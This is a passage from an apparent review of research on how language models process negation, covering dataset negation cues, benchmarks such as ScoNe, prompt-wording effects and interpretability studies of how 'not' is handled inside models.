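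Elkins and Chun counted every "disagree" in response to "should not" as an endorsement, so the second figure doesn't mean that the models recommended the action 77% of the time. The rates of agreement, which can be calculated from their figures, are easier to interpret. If a model with a stable opinion always has to agree or disagree, its two rates should add up to 100%.

| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | Sum |
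|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 24% | 23% | 47% |
| US commercial models | 25% | 66% | 91% |
| Chinese models | 37% | 79% | 116% |

The small models disagreed with both proposals about three-quarters of the time. They may have ignored "not" or been biased toward the word "disagree" whatever the proposal was. They may also have been rejecting the robbery itself, because the prompt didn't specify what agreeing or disagreeing referred to.

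Human coding supports the more cautious reading. Annotators read 198 responses, including the explanations that followed each decision. Of the 102 responses the original method counted as endorsements, 39 weren't, and 25 of those 39 opposed the action. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, the researchers estimated that genuine support across all the models was 34% with "should" and 26% with "should not". The small open models were the least coherent, and their explanations contradicted their decisions in 32% of responses.

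In one of the paper's examples, small models handled "not" consistently. The dilemma involves a soldier ordered to fire on a building, and the models' endorsement was 100% with both wordings. Under the paper's scoring, this means they always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that he should not. Elkins and Chun say the models ignored the negation, but a model that ignored "not" would have agreed with both statements.

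*Syntactic Framing Fragility* (Elkins and Chun, 2026), a companion audit of 23 models, reports endorsement rates of 80% to 97% for some models under negated wordings. It uses the same scoring rule, so the same caution applies to these figures. Neither study tested whether models obey prohibitions. The dilemmas ask for an opinion about someone else's action, and a model that gives inconsistent opinions might still follow a clear order.

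### "Do not mention X"

A prohibition has to name what it forbids, which may make a model more likely to mention it. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, tested this with about 5,000 prompts built from a template. A typical prompt asks for a text about farm animals, forbids any mention of sheep and continues with up to 1,024 tokens of filler. The researchers then measured the probability that the next word would be "sheep".

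Mann and colleagues tested nine open models, and in most of them the forbidden word was more probable soon after the instruction than after the longest fillers. They call this an ironic rebound, after the finding that people who try not to think of a white bear often think of one. The effect was strongest when the filler discussed the same topic. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

The comparison can't separate the effect of the prohibition from the effect of mentioning the word. Any recently mentioned word may become more probable, with or without "do not" before it, and this effect would fade as more text follows. Filler about cows and pigs could also make "sheep" more likely through word association. The study's prompts without the prohibition also left out the forbidden word. To show that forbidding a word backfires, the study would have needed prompts that mention the word without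 forbidding it.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) measured how easily a concept could be recovered from models' internal values when the prompt mentioned it normally, included an instruction to suppress it, or left it out. Overall, recovery was easiest after a normal mention, somewhat harder after an instruction to suppress the concept, and much harder when the concept was absent. A few attention heads showed the reverse order for the first two conditions.

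Prohibiting a word thus seems to only partly offset the effect of mentioning it. This would explain why a forbidden word can be more probable than if the prompt had never contained it, even when the model has registered "do not". These results don't show that the model will write the word, because Mann and colleagues measured probabilities instead of complete replies, and a concept can be detectable inside a model without appearing in its answer.

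## When negation words act as a signal for a label

A model can give a negation word too much weight by treating it as evidence for the label "no", "negative" or "contradiction", whatever the sentence means. For example, "Everyone is awake" entails "Nobody is asleep", but a model with this shortcut would call the pair a contradiction because of the word "nobody". This differs from answering "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain, which gives "not" too little weight. Both errors come from word associations, between "nobody" and "contradiction" in the first case and between "Spain" and "Madrid" in the second.

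### Negation words in inference datasets

For the SNLI corpus of sentence pairs, Bowman and colleagues had crowd workers read a premise taken from an image caption and write three hypotheses: one definitely true, one possibly true and one definitely false. MultiNLI later applied the same method to ten genres of text. Workers could easily write a false sentence by adding a negation. For a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks, one worker wrote the false hypothesis that she "is not taking money for any of her sticks".

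Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, tested how much such habits reveal the label. They trained a simple classifier on the hypotheses alone, without the premises needed to judge properly whether each hypothesis follows. The classifier still got 67.0% of the SNLI test set right, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI's two test sets it scored 53.9% and 52.3%, compared with about 35%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, got similar results with a neural network, 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MultiNLI.

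Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word indicates a label with a simple ratio:

P(label | word) = count of the word with that label / total count of the word

Examples containing negation words are often labeled as contradictions. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) reports that "Nobody" occurs 592 times in its SNLI training data, and 93% of those cases are contradictions. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports a contradiction ratio of 100% for the phrase "nobody is".

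Negation explains only part of the classifier's success, however, because even the words most typical of contradiction are rare. None of the top five occurred in more than 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions or 7.6% of MultiNLI's. The classifier could also use other habits of the crowd workers, who often wrote "sleeping" to contradict an activity and "animal" to generalise from "dog".

Such training data contains few examples that contradict the shortcut. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) used a MultiNLI training set of 206,175 pairs, of which only 1,521 (0.7%) were entailments with "nobody", "no", "never" or "nothing". Standard models tended to do worst on neutral pairs with one of these words. In earlier work on models trained on SNLI, adding negation words to the hypotheses lowered accuracy to almost zero when the correct label was entailment or neutral.

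Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher removes every contradiction that contains "no", the word then occurs mostly with the other two labels and becomes a cue for those. Replacing the crowd workers with language models doesn't remove the correlation either. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* found that false hypotheses written by language models also contain words such as "nobody", "no" and "not".

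### How often the negation matters

A correlation between negation and contradiction would be harmless if the negation always determined the label. In *An Analysis of Natural Language Inference Benchmarks through the Lens of Negation*, Hossain, Kovatchev and colleagues (2020) read 100 pairs with negation from each of several corpora and asked whether removing the negation would change the correct label. The table shows how often the label would stay the same.

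| Correct label | SNLI | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 38% | 78% |
| Neutral | 93% | 83% |
| Contradiction | 24% | 24% |
| All | 48% | 52% |

The percentages are rough because each set of 100 pairs is split among three labels, but they show that negation usually matters in the contradictions, so it has a high probability of necessity there. It is mostly irrelevant in neutral pairs. A model can therefore do fairly well on these corpora with a shortcut, either ignoring negation or treating it as a sign of contradiction.

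Three pairs from the study show how to tell these shortcuts apart. The last two columns give the answer each shortcut would produce.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label | Ignoring negation | Negation means contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people are working on computers. | Two people are not near computers. | Contradiction | Entailment | Contradiction |
| Young man walking dog. | The man is not walking his cat. | Entailment | Contradiction | Contradiction |
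| A man with no shirt on is performing with a baton. | A man is doing things with a baton. | Entailment | Entailment | Contradiction |

The first pair detects a model that ignores negation, and the third detects one that treats negation as a cue for a label. An error on the second pair doesn't show which of these shortcuts the model used.

Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco (2022), in *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora*, asked the same question about eight other corpora. One had no negations in the part they examined. In the other seven, a reader could ignore between 45.1% and 100% of the negations, depending on the corpus, and still give the right answer. They then trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on each corpus and tested it. On a set of commonsense questions, it scored 0.62 out of 1 when the negation was irrelevant and 0.47 when it mattered. The gap was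 larger (0.92 against 0.67) on QNLI, a test of whether a text answers a question, but only about 20 QNLI pairs had a negation that mattered.

### Adding an irrelevant negation

In *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested whether chat models use the negation cue. They added a statement such as "and green is not red" to the end of each hypothesis in 3,000 MultiNLI pairs with balanced labels. Because the statement is always true, the correct label stays the same. Ignoring the statement would not reduce a model's accuracy, so this test can detect only the shortcut that gives negation too much weight.

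The table shows accuracy before and after the addition, first without prompt examples and then with three ordinary MultiNLI examples.

| Model | Original, no examples | Negation added, no examples | Original, three examples | Negation added, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 85.6% | 54.3% | 83.9% | 49.7% |
| Gemini-Pro | 76.2% | 53.1% | 77.9% | 45.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.7% | 39.8% | 61.7% | 50.0% |
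| Llama-2-70B | 57.7% | 52.4% | 57.8% | 45.2% |
| Llama-2-13B | 54.3% | 54.6% | 59.1% | 50.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 49.4% | 38.1% | 63.9% | 40.9% |

GPT-4 had the highest accuracy on the original pairs but lost over 30 points both with and without examples. The loss was larger with examples in five of the eight models tested, including GPT-4. Among the newer models, Llama-3-70B fell from 74.5% to 59.7% without examples, and Llama-3-8B fell from 62.2% to 51.6%. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how current systems would perform.

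The drop in accuracy doesn't by itself show that the models associate "not" with contradiction. A remark about green and red is odd in a hypothesis, and a model may answer "neutral" because the premise never mentions colours. Also, one of the six added statements, "and history never change", isn't obviously true.

Another test by Yuan and colleagues, useful for comparison, added affirmative statements such as "and red is red", repeated five times. Both kinds of addition come at the end of the hypothesis. The study's detailed results appear to come from prompts that asked for step-by-step reasoning without examples, so the table uses that setting throughout.

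| Model | Original | Affirmative addition | Negated addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.3% | 71.2% | 58.3% |
| Gemini-Pro | 72.7% | 62.4% | 65.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 64.7% | 50.7% | 51.5% |
| Llama-2-70B | 60.3% | 55.1% | 56.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 69.6% | 47.3% | 46.3% |

Negation made a clear difference for GPT-4, which lost 13 points more with the negated addition than with the affirmative one. ChatGLM3-6B, which isn't in the table, lost 5 points more. For the other six models, the effects of the two additions were within 3 points of each other, so most of their loss may come from the irrelevant text. The comparison could understate the effect of negation, because the affirmative additions were longer and may have been more distracting.

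Yuan and colleagues report that adding negation led GPT-4 and Llama-2-13B to answer "contradiction" more often, which is direct evidence of the shortcut, but only for these two models. When the prompt had no examples, the added negation hardly changed Llama-2-13B's accuracy, perhaps because the model originally answered "entailment" too often and the extra "contradiction" answers corrected some of those errors.

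The effect was smaller when the models classified film reviews. Adding the same kind of statement lowered GPT-4's accuracy from 93.0% to 90.2% and Llama-2-7B's from 84.1% to 76.1%, and the models labelled more reviews as negative.

### Negation in and out of scope

The tests described so far vary whether a negation is present or relevant. ScoNe, the benchmark by She and colleagues, also varies how many negations there are and what they apply to. It has 1,202 sets of six sentence pairs. In each pair below, the hypothesis repeats the premise but replaces "horse" with "racehorse", and the model must decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis. The premises are shortened.

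Without negation, falling off a horse doesn't entail falling off a racehorse. One negation in scope reverses the relation, because someone who did not fall off any horse did not fall off a racehorse. A second negation in scope restores the original relation. The last column shows the accuracy of text-davinci-003, an instruction-trained version of GPT-3, with the best prompt the researchers tried.

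| Negations | Premise | Entailed? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The cowboy fell off a horse. | No | 99% |
| One, out of scope | The cowboy did not fear anything, until he fell off a horse. | No | 97% |
| Two, out of scope | The cowboy, who was not old, was not proud that he fell off a horse. | No | 98% |
| Two, in scope | There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse. | No | 89% |
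| One, in scope | The cowboy did not fall off a horse. | Yes | 69% |
| One in scope, one out | The cowboy did not fall off a horse, but the competition was not important. | Yes | 43% |

The benchmark also has pairs whose hypothesis is the more general sentence, so each answer is correct for about half the pairs in every row. A model that always answered "no" to negated pairs would score about 50% on them.

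On the first four rows, where ignoring negation does no harm, text-davinci-003 averaged 96%, but on the last two it averaged only 56%. Its overall accuracy was 82%, compared with two-thirds for a model that ignores negation. The overall figure obscures the gap between the rows because the first four count for twice as much as the last two.

### What prompt examples did

She and colleagues tried six prompt formats, with and without solved examples. The table gives the accuracy of text-davinci-003 without examples and then with them.

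| Prompt format | No negation | One negation in scope | Two negations in scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise and hypothesis, then "Yes, No, or Maybe?" | 74% → 86% | 44% → 36% | 55% → 83% |
| "Is it true that if ..., then ...?" | 79% → 92% | 52% → 34% | 50% → 62% |
| "If ..., then .... Is this true?" | 98% → 94% | 66% → 36% | 43% → 64% |
| "Assume that .... Is it then definitely true that ...?" | 69% → 98% | 62% → 51% | 51% → 83% |
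| Step-by-step reasoning | 90% → 99% | 52% → 69% | 72% → 89% |

In four formats, examples made the model less accurate when one negation was in scope and more accurate when two were. We would expect this if the examples made the model ignore negation more consistently. If the model treated "not" as a sign for "no", it would give a fixed answer and score about 50%, which would not explain scores such as 34%.

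The sixth format scored exactly 50% in every condition, with or without examples, probably because of the scoring rule. The format's examples used the labels "entailment" and "neutral", but the researchers counted an answer as entailment only if it contained the word "yes". They would therefore have counted a correct reply of "entailment" as "neutral".

The decline in the other formats is surprising given the examples. In the sample prompts that She and colleagues printed for these four formats, every example has one negation in scope and one out of scope, and the labels are correct and balanced. One example shows that a man who owns neither a dog nor a cat owns neither a retriever nor a cat. The examples fit a simple rule of answering "yes" if the hypothesis has the more specific noun. That rule would have been right when one negation was in scope and wrong when there was no negation. The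 model's results mostly moved in the opposite direction, so a spurious correlation in these examples is an unlikely cause of the decline.

The reasoning prompt gained 17 points when one negation was in scope, but for each query the researchers had chosen two examples with the same arrangement of negations. The gain therefore can't be credited to reasoning alone, especially since the same prompt without examples scored only 52%. Even matched examples didn't help when one negation was in scope and another was out of scope, and accuracy fell from 46% to 43%.

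Newer small models aren't necessarily better at this task. Tan and Blanco report that, without examples, Llama-3.2-1B scores 49.2% overall and Llama-3.2-3B scores 53.4%. These scores are too close to chance to show much about how the two models treat negation.

### Why the narrative version went well

She and colleagues also had text-davinci-003 complete 74 sets of three short stories. In one set, Glen either is or is not a fan of learning mathematics, and then discovers that his new school requires a calculus course. The third version says that he "isn't just a fan" but is obsessive, so it contains a negation even though he likes the subject. The researchers judged whether each continuation made sense.

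| | No negation | One in scope | One out of scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without examples | 99% | 90% | 88% | 92% |
| With four examples | 93% | 100% | 93% | 95% |

A model that ignored negation should have failed when the negation was in scope, and one that treated every "not" as a sign of dislike should have failed on stories like the one about the obsessive Glen. The model did well in both cases, so it could use the scope of a negation, at least in this setting.

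She and her colleagues suggest that the stories are closer to the text the model learned from than inference questions are. The scoring may also have been more lenient, because many continuations of a story can make sense, including vague ones, whereas an inference question has one correct answer. The researchers graded the continuations themselves, but they agreed on 216 of 222 without examples and 220 of 222 with them, and left out those they disagreed on.

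### Which rule did DeBERTa learn?

ScoNe's six conditions can also show which rule a trained model follows. She et al. first tested DeBERTa, a model related to BERT, after training it on three inference datasets that included MultiNLI. It scored between 81.5% and 91% on the four conditions where a model can ignore negation and still answer correctly, and 5% on the other two. The model mostly ignored negation, even though training on MultiNLI can teach a model to rely on it too much. One possible reason is that both sentences in a ScoNe example usually contain the same negation, whereas the cue in MultiNLI is a negation in the hypothesis.

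The researchers then trained the model further on MoNLI, the dataset they had used to build ScoNe. About half of MoNLI's pairs have no negation, and the rest have one negation in scope. The table compares the result with five simple rules. Each rule starts with the answer that would be correct without negation and reverses it under the stated condition.

| When the rule reverses the answer | None | One out | Two out | Two in | One in | One in, one out |
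|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Any negation word | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Exactly one negation word | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Exactly one negation in scope | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| At least one negation in scope | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| DeBERTa after MoNLI | 96.2% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 8.9% | 100% | 100% |

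Only the fifth rule comes close in every column. The model seems to have learned that a negation in scope reverses the answer, but not that a second one reverses it back. Training on MoNLI doesn't distinguish "exactly one" from "at least one", because none of its sentences has two negations in scope. RoBERTa showed the same pattern after the same training, scoring 4.5% on two negations in scope and at least 85% on everything else.

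MoNLI also fits the cruder rule "reverse the answer whenever there is a negation word", but neither model followed it. So a negation word can be a perfect signal in the training data without the model relying on it alone.

This doesn't prove that the models worked out the scope of each negation. In the cowboy sentences, a rule that checks only whether the verb next to "horse" is negated gives the same answers as the fifth rule. A premise such as "It is not true that the cowboy fell off a horse" would distinguish the two rules, because the negation is in scope but far from the verb. After training on ScoNe itself, both models scored 100% in all six conditions, but the test items used new nouns in the same kinds of sentences, so these scores don't prove that the models worked out scope either.

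### When the prompt links "not" to a label

A few-shot prompt can contain the same correlation as a training set, especially if its examples come from that set. Suppose three hypotheses in a prompt contain "Nobody", and each has a 93% chance of being a contradiction, as in SNLI. The chance that all three are contradictions is 0.93^3, or about 80%.

Tang and colleagues' experiments make it plausible that a model would pick up a correlation between "not" and a label, since even an irrelevant word like "movie" could act as a cue when it occurred with only one label. But "not" also changes the meaning of a sentence, so a model might treat it differently from an irrelevant word.

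Yuan and colleagues come closest to testing this. They gave GPT-3.5-Turbo three random examples from their negation test, each ending in an irrelevant negated statement. Accuracy on that test was 46.0%, versus 50.0% with ordinary MultiNLI examples and 39.8% with no examples. So the examples with irrelevant negation didn't teach the model to disregard it any better than ordinary examples did. The experiment doesn't show what happens when negation is associated with one label, because every example contained a negation, whatever its label.

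The inference prompts from She and colleagues leave the same gap. In each printed prompt, either all the examples contain a negation or none do, and the labels are balanced, so negation doesn't predict the label. A direct test would compare two prompts with equal numbers of each label, one with "not" only in the contradictions and the other with "not" equally often under every label. If the first prompt led to more "contradiction" answers than the second on entailments with an irrelevant "not", the model would have learned the cue from the prompt. These studies give evidence that some models use the shortcut, but without that comparison they don't establish that prompt examples create it.

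### "Incorrect" and "not correct"

A model that reacts to the word "not" itself might answer differently when a prefix expresses the same negation. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* compared questions such as "Is it incorrect that...?" with "Is it not correct that...?". It tested 29 models without examples and with reasoning switched off where possible. Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not", and 25 models did better with the prefix.

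| Model | Accuracy, prefix | Accuracy, "not" | "Yes" answers, prefix | "Yes" answers, "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 23.5% | 84.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 10.0% | 66.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 18.1% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 23.8% | 58.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.7% | 59.1% | 31.1% | 17.1% |

With "not" in the question, "Yes" became more common in 22 of the 29 models, including the strongest ones. It should have become less common if "not" acted as a signal for "No". The result is consistent with models either reading the question as a request for agreement or ignoring "not", since both lead to the answer that would be right for "Is it correct that...?".

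The position of "not" matters too. Average accuracy was 29.2% for questions that began "Does it not follow that...?" but 56.5% for those that began "Is it not probable that...?", which is similar to the result for "Is it incorrect that...?". The word "not" alone therefore can't explain the errors.

Tan and Blanco found a smaller difference in the other direction on CondaQA, a set of questions about passages with negation. Llama-3.2-3B answered 56.4% of questions correctly when the negation was an affix and 60.5% when it was a single word such as "not". This comparison is less controlled because the two groups contain different questions. But its result agrees with that of the matched questions about "incorrect" and "not correct", where Llama-3.2-3B was one of the four models that did better with "not".

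## What happens inside a model that reads "not"

A wrong answer alone doesn't show whether a model ignored "not" or processed it too weakly to change the result. Zhou et al. and Yoon et al. looked inside open models with up to 12 billion weights to find out which happens. Both found that "not" usually has an effect even when the answer is wrong, but they disagree about why that effect is so often too weak to change the answer.

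### Accuracy and sensitivity

Zhou and colleagues tested six base models of about 7 billion weights on 648 pairs of prompts, made from 162 questions in four wordings. One pair is "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a ___" and "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___". Each version has one designated answer, here "frog" and "dog". The researchers used two measures:

- Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the correct answer has the higher score. For the negated prompt, this means that the log-odds of "dog" over "frog" are above zero.
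- Sensitivity is the share of pairs in which those log-odds are higher with "not" than in the plain version, even if they stay below zero.

Suppose the log-odds of "dog" over "frog" are −2.5 in the plain prompt and −0.5 in the negated one. The odds of "dog" are about seven times as high with "not", so the pair counts towards sensitivity. But "frog" is still more probable, so the model gets the negated prompt wrong.

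| Model | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, negated | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% |
| Gemma-2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% |
| OLMo-2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% |

The low accuracy doesn't depend much on the choice of "dog" as the answer. When the researchers averaged the scores of several correct and several incorrect words, accuracy on the negated prompts was still only 53% to 64%.

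Sensitivity is a lenient measure, because a rise from −2.5 to −2.4 counts as much as a rise to −0.5. The word "indeed" could also make "frog" more likely in the plain prompt, and then the log-odds would differ between the two versions even in a model that ignores "not". A check with randomly chosen answer words showed that the shifts weren't due to chance, but it couldn't rule out this effect. Experiments that change the model's internal values give better evidence that "not" matters.

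In the formula for NeQA, u is the probability that a model registers "not" and therefore switches its answer. Llama-3.1's accuracy corresponds to a u of about 0.51, but "not" moved its scores in the right direction in 97.4% of pairs. A low u can therefore mean that the model registered the word but its scores didn't move far enough to switch its answer.

### From "not" to an answer

As well as attention heads, each layer of a transformer has a feed-forward component, which transforms the values at each position separately. Zhou and colleagues traced the following route through the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and found a similar pattern in Mistral-7B:

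1. In the first few layers, attention copies information about "not" to the position of "amphibian". By layer 4, a simple classifier could tell almost perfectly from the values at that position whether the prompt was negated.
2. In the middle layers, mainly around layer 14, attention carries information about "not an amphibian" to the end of the prompt, where the model predicts the next word.
3. In roughly layers 17 to 25, feed-forward components turn this information into support for particular answers.
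4. Around layer 17, other attention heads raise the score of "frog", the word associated with "amphibian". This works against the correct answer.

The evidence for the first step shows only that the information is present, since a classifier can pick up differences that the model never uses. The second step has stronger support. When the researchers disabled attention around layer 14, or replaced its output with the output from the plain prompt, accuracy on negated prompts fell sharply. Disabling attention around layer 17 raised that accuracy.

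The information arriving at the end of the prompt could affect the model's answer in two ways. Under the construction hypothesis, the model builds a representation of "not an amphibian" that favours words such as "mammal". Under the suppression hypothesis, it starts with animals in general and lowers the scores of amphibians.

To compare the two, the researchers applied the logit lens to the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18. They recorded the ten words that each output promoted most and the ten it suppressed most, and a language model then judged which were relevant. In over 80% of the prompts, at least one promoted word fitted the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas" or "inland" for "not located near the ocean". In over 30%, at least one suppressed word was related to the phrase without "not", such as "Europeans" for "Europe". Zhou and colleagues conclude that models do both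 but rely more on construction.

These percentages probably exaggerate the difference. Many more words fit "not a gas" than are closely related to "gas", so a match for construction is easier to find by chance. The judging was also generous, as the instructions gave "Remaining" as evidence for "not biodegradable". The researchers judged only the negated prompts, so they can't say how often words like "solid" would have appeared without "not".

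They also looked for construction in the feed-forward components, using a tool that breaks a component's output into simpler features. For a list of operating systems that are not open source, one feature promoted "Windows" and ".exe". They found such features for 8 of about 20 prompts.

### Switching off late attention

To test whether late attention causes the errors, Zhou and colleagues used an intervention they call attention sinking. From a chosen layer onwards, they let attention heads attend only to the first token and the current one. The heads could then not bring in information from the rest of the prompt, but the feed-forward components continued to work. The first token is a natural choice because heads often attend to it when they have no other function. On these prompts, the first and current tokens already received 64% to 80% of the attention from the final position.

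The table shows accuracy on negated prompts with the best starting layer for each model. The last column, calculated from the researchers' figures, gives the share of the gap between plain and negated accuracy that the intervention closed.

| Model | Before | After | Starting layer | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 | 50.5% | 67.8% | 17 of 32 | 39% |
| Qwen2.5 | 57.6% | 65.4% | 23 of 28 | 22% |
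| Qwen3 | 55.7% | 64.2% | 28 of 36 | 24% |
| Gemma-2 | 49.7% | 66.1% | 27 of 42 | 35% |
| Mistral-v0.1 | 45.2% | 65.9% | 18 of 32 | 41% |
| OLMo-2 | 54.0% | 68.7% | 21 of 32 | 35% |

Accuracy on the plain prompts stayed close to its original level, so the intervention didn't simply damage the models' knowledge. Skipping the entire late layers, including their feed-forward components, helped less. In Llama-3.1 it raised accuracy only to 53.6%. This fits the third step of the route, in which late feed-forward components help produce the correct answer.

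Zhou and colleagues attribute the models' poor accuracy to late attention, but their results support only the claim that it contributes. Even with the best starting layer, about a third of the negated answers were still wrong, and most of the gap remained in every model. This may be partly because the intervention also removes useful attention. The researchers acknowledge that switching off a narrower range of layers might work better.

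The gains are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the best layer on the same prompts they used to measure the improvement. With only 162 distinct questions, the best of about 30 layers could look several points better than it is. This could account for much of the roughly 8-point gain in the two Qwen models, but probably not for the 17-point gain in Llama-3.1.

### When the shortcut appears in training

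Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages of pretraining. Accuracy on the negated prompts dropped steeply early on, then recovered and levelled off. The model was sensitive to "not" from early in pretraining. The researchers infer that the harmful attention heads formed early in training and produced a systematic preference for the wrong answer.

The drop is good evidence that the errors aren't random guesses, but explaining it doesn't require a new mechanism. The NeQA formula predicts the same curve if a model learns facts before it responds to "not" strongly enough to change its answers. Applying the attention-sink intervention to each saved version would show when late attention began to do harm.

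### Suppressing Madrid and promoting Paris

Yoon and colleagues examined four models from their benchmark, where models often answered "Madrid" when asked what is not the capital of Spain. Their main results come from Gemma 3 12B. They first studied cases where the model did give a suitable alternative.

Researchers traced the effect of "not" by swapping parts of the attention output between plain and negated prompts. In layers 8 to 11, "not" mainly affected the words that specify the type of answer, such as "the capital of". In layers 22 to 25, these and other words in the question affected the final position. The direct path from "not" to the final position had little effect.

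In Gemma, "not" shifted the model's internal values at the final position in a similar direction whatever the question was. Subtracting the average shift at a single layer restored the original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. The same subtraction worked much less well in two other models. At the layer the researchers chose for detailed comparison, it had almost no effect in Llama 3.1 8B and raised the share of original answers in Qwen3.5-9B from 1% to 12%. The evidence for a common negation signal is therefore strongest in Gemma.

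According to Yoon and colleagues, this signal leads to three changes in later layers:

- Some attention heads attend less to "Spain", which weakens the retrieval of "Madrid".
- Other heads attend more to "the capital of", which supports cities in general.
- Certain neurons (single units in the feed-forward components) favour a particular city, such as Paris.

The neurons tend to favour the same candidate answers for different questions of one type. This would explain why models have default answers to negated questions, even when the default is the answer they should avoid. The researchers contrast this with psychological accounts in which people first represent the statement without the negation, then use it to work out what to exclude.

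These neurons seem to work largely by suppressing "Madrid", although some also promote other cities. When the researchers doubled the effect of "not" on 256 selected neurons, the log-probability of the original answer fell by 8.26 and that of the alternative fell by 1.06, so the alternative gained only relative to the original answer.

### Why the original answer survives

Yoon and colleagues then compared negated questions on which Gemma 3 12B changed its answer with those on which it gave the same answer again. The table shows how much attention one head in layer 31 gave to the words that identify the original answer, such as "Spain".

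| Outcome of the negated question | Attention in plain question | Attention in negated question |
|---|---|---|
| Model changed its answer | 36.3% | 8.6% |
| Model repeated its answer | 38.1% | 17.2% |

The head responded to "not" in both groups, but less strongly when the model repeated its answer. Differences between the questions can't fully explain this, because for 150 questions the outcome depended on the form of the negation, such as "not" or "never". On these questions, attention was 8.5% when the answer changed and 16.2% when it didn't. The researchers conclude that the mechanism for negation is active when the model fails, but too weak. They used this diagnosis to design a training method called adaptive logit inversion training.

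The attention figures are better evidence of a weak response than of its cause. In 606 cases where the model had repeated its answer, the researchers removed everything that five such heads took from words like "Spain", which changed only 5% of the answers. Doubling the effect of "not" on the selected neurons changed 41%, and doing both changed 42%. The pattern was similar in the other three models, where doing both changed between 33% and 46% of the repeated answers. The neurons therefore appear to matter much more than the heads, but even with both interventions, more than half of the failures persisted in every model.

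The researchers also tested whether models repeat the answers they are most confident in because the heads that retrieve an answer such as "Madrid" support it more strongly when the model is more confident. They measured this support in the plain questions and found it was no stronger in failures than in successes in any of the four models, so the link between confidence and repetition must have some other source.

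### Construction against suppression

The two accounts differ on several points:

| | Zhou and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Typical prompt | "An animal that is not an amphibian is a ___" | "What is not the capital of Spain?" |
| Models examined in detail | Two base models, 7 and 8 billion weights | Four models, 4 to 12 billion weights, mostly instruction-trained |
| What "not" affects first | The negated phrase | The words for the type of answer |
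| Source of a correct answer | Mostly construction of "not an amphibian", with some suppression | Suppression of "Madrid", with support for cities and a default alternative |
| Source of errors | Late attention promotes "frog" | The response to "not" is too weak or favours the original answer |

The disagreement about construction may come mostly from the prompts. "Not an amphibian" suggests familiar groups such as mammals and birds, so a model could have a useful representation of it. "Not the capital of Spain" applies to every other city in the world, and these cities have little else in common, so a model can do little more than avoid Madrid and choose another city.

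A third study gives this explanation some support. *How Language Models Compute Negation* examined negated statements of fact in Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models. It reports that negation first combines with information about the relation, such as "capital of", and that later layers reduce attention to the subject. Yoon and colleagues found something close to this with similar prompts. However, both studies used Gemma 3 models, so their results could agree because of the shared models as well as the similar prompts.

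Both explanations can also fit the same error. Suppose "not" adds 1.5 to the log-odds of the correct answer, and the association with the original answer subtracts 2.0. The net effect is −0.5, and one could equally say that the association is too strong or that the response to "not" is too weak.

They do disagree about where the support for the wrong answer comes from. If late attention supplies much of it, removing late attention should correct many errors, as it did for Zhou and colleagues. Yoon and colleagues corrected few errors by removing attention, but this doesn't contradict the earlier result. They removed only what five heads took from a few words, whereas the attention-sink intervention affected every head from a given layer onwards.

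Testing both sets of prompts and both interventions on the same model could settle much of this. Llama 3.1 8B would be a good choice because both studies examined a version of it. If the prompts explain the difference, the model should rely on construction for "not an amphibian" and on suppression for "not the capital of Spain". If sinking late attention also stopped it from answering "Madrid", the shortcut that Zhou and colleagues found would apply beyond their own prompts. The researchers would need to choose the layers using half of the questions and test them on the other half.

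### Late attention in prohibitions

Late attention does not always favour the wrong word. In *Semantic Gravity Wells*, Rana (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions, each with an obvious one-word answer, and told it not to use that word, such as naming the capital of France without using "Paris". The model used the forbidden word in 5% of its replies when the word's original probability was below 20%, but in 44% when it was at least 80%.

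Rana then measured how much each component added to the forbidden word's logit. For the most probable words, the last layer's contributions were as follows.

| | Feed-forward | Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Model avoided the word | +9.7 | −1.2 |
| Model used the word | +12.4 | −0.8 |

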